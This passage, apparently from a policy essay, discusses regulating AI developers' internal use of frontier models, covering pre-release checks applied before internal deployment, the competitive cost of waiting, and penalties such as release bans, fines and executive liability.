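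Keeping a model internal protects the public from customers who would misuse it and leaves fewer copies running. It does nothing about theft or misuse by employees, and an internal agent often has fewer safeguards and more access to important systems than a customer's would. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, which is right about every danger except misuse by customers. The company added that its responsibility starts in training.

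The obvious remedy is to apply the same checks before wide internal use as before release. This would raise Cᵢ to the level of Cᵣ, so a company would gain nothing by holding a model back to avoid the rules. Developers would dislike the change because their researchers would have to wait for models they now get within days of training. If agents double the pace of research, a lab would lose about a month of progress for each month it waited, and a foreign rival without such a rule would not have to wait. Limited use under close monitoring, like the use that revealed the faults in OpenAI's long-running model, could shorten the wait.

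The senators' bill would punish a developer by forbidding it to release its models, which is no threat to a company that doesn't plan to. One penalty Kwon and Casper list is a ban on releases until a company has fixed the problems with its internal use. That would hurt a developer that needs customers to pay for its chips, but one with enough money to last a year without sales would lose much less, and its staff could go on using its best models. Fines in proportion to revenue would likewise do little if revenue is low. Kwon and Casper also suggest holding executives personally liable if they knowingly misrepresent what their internal models can do, a penalty that works whether or not the company sells anything.
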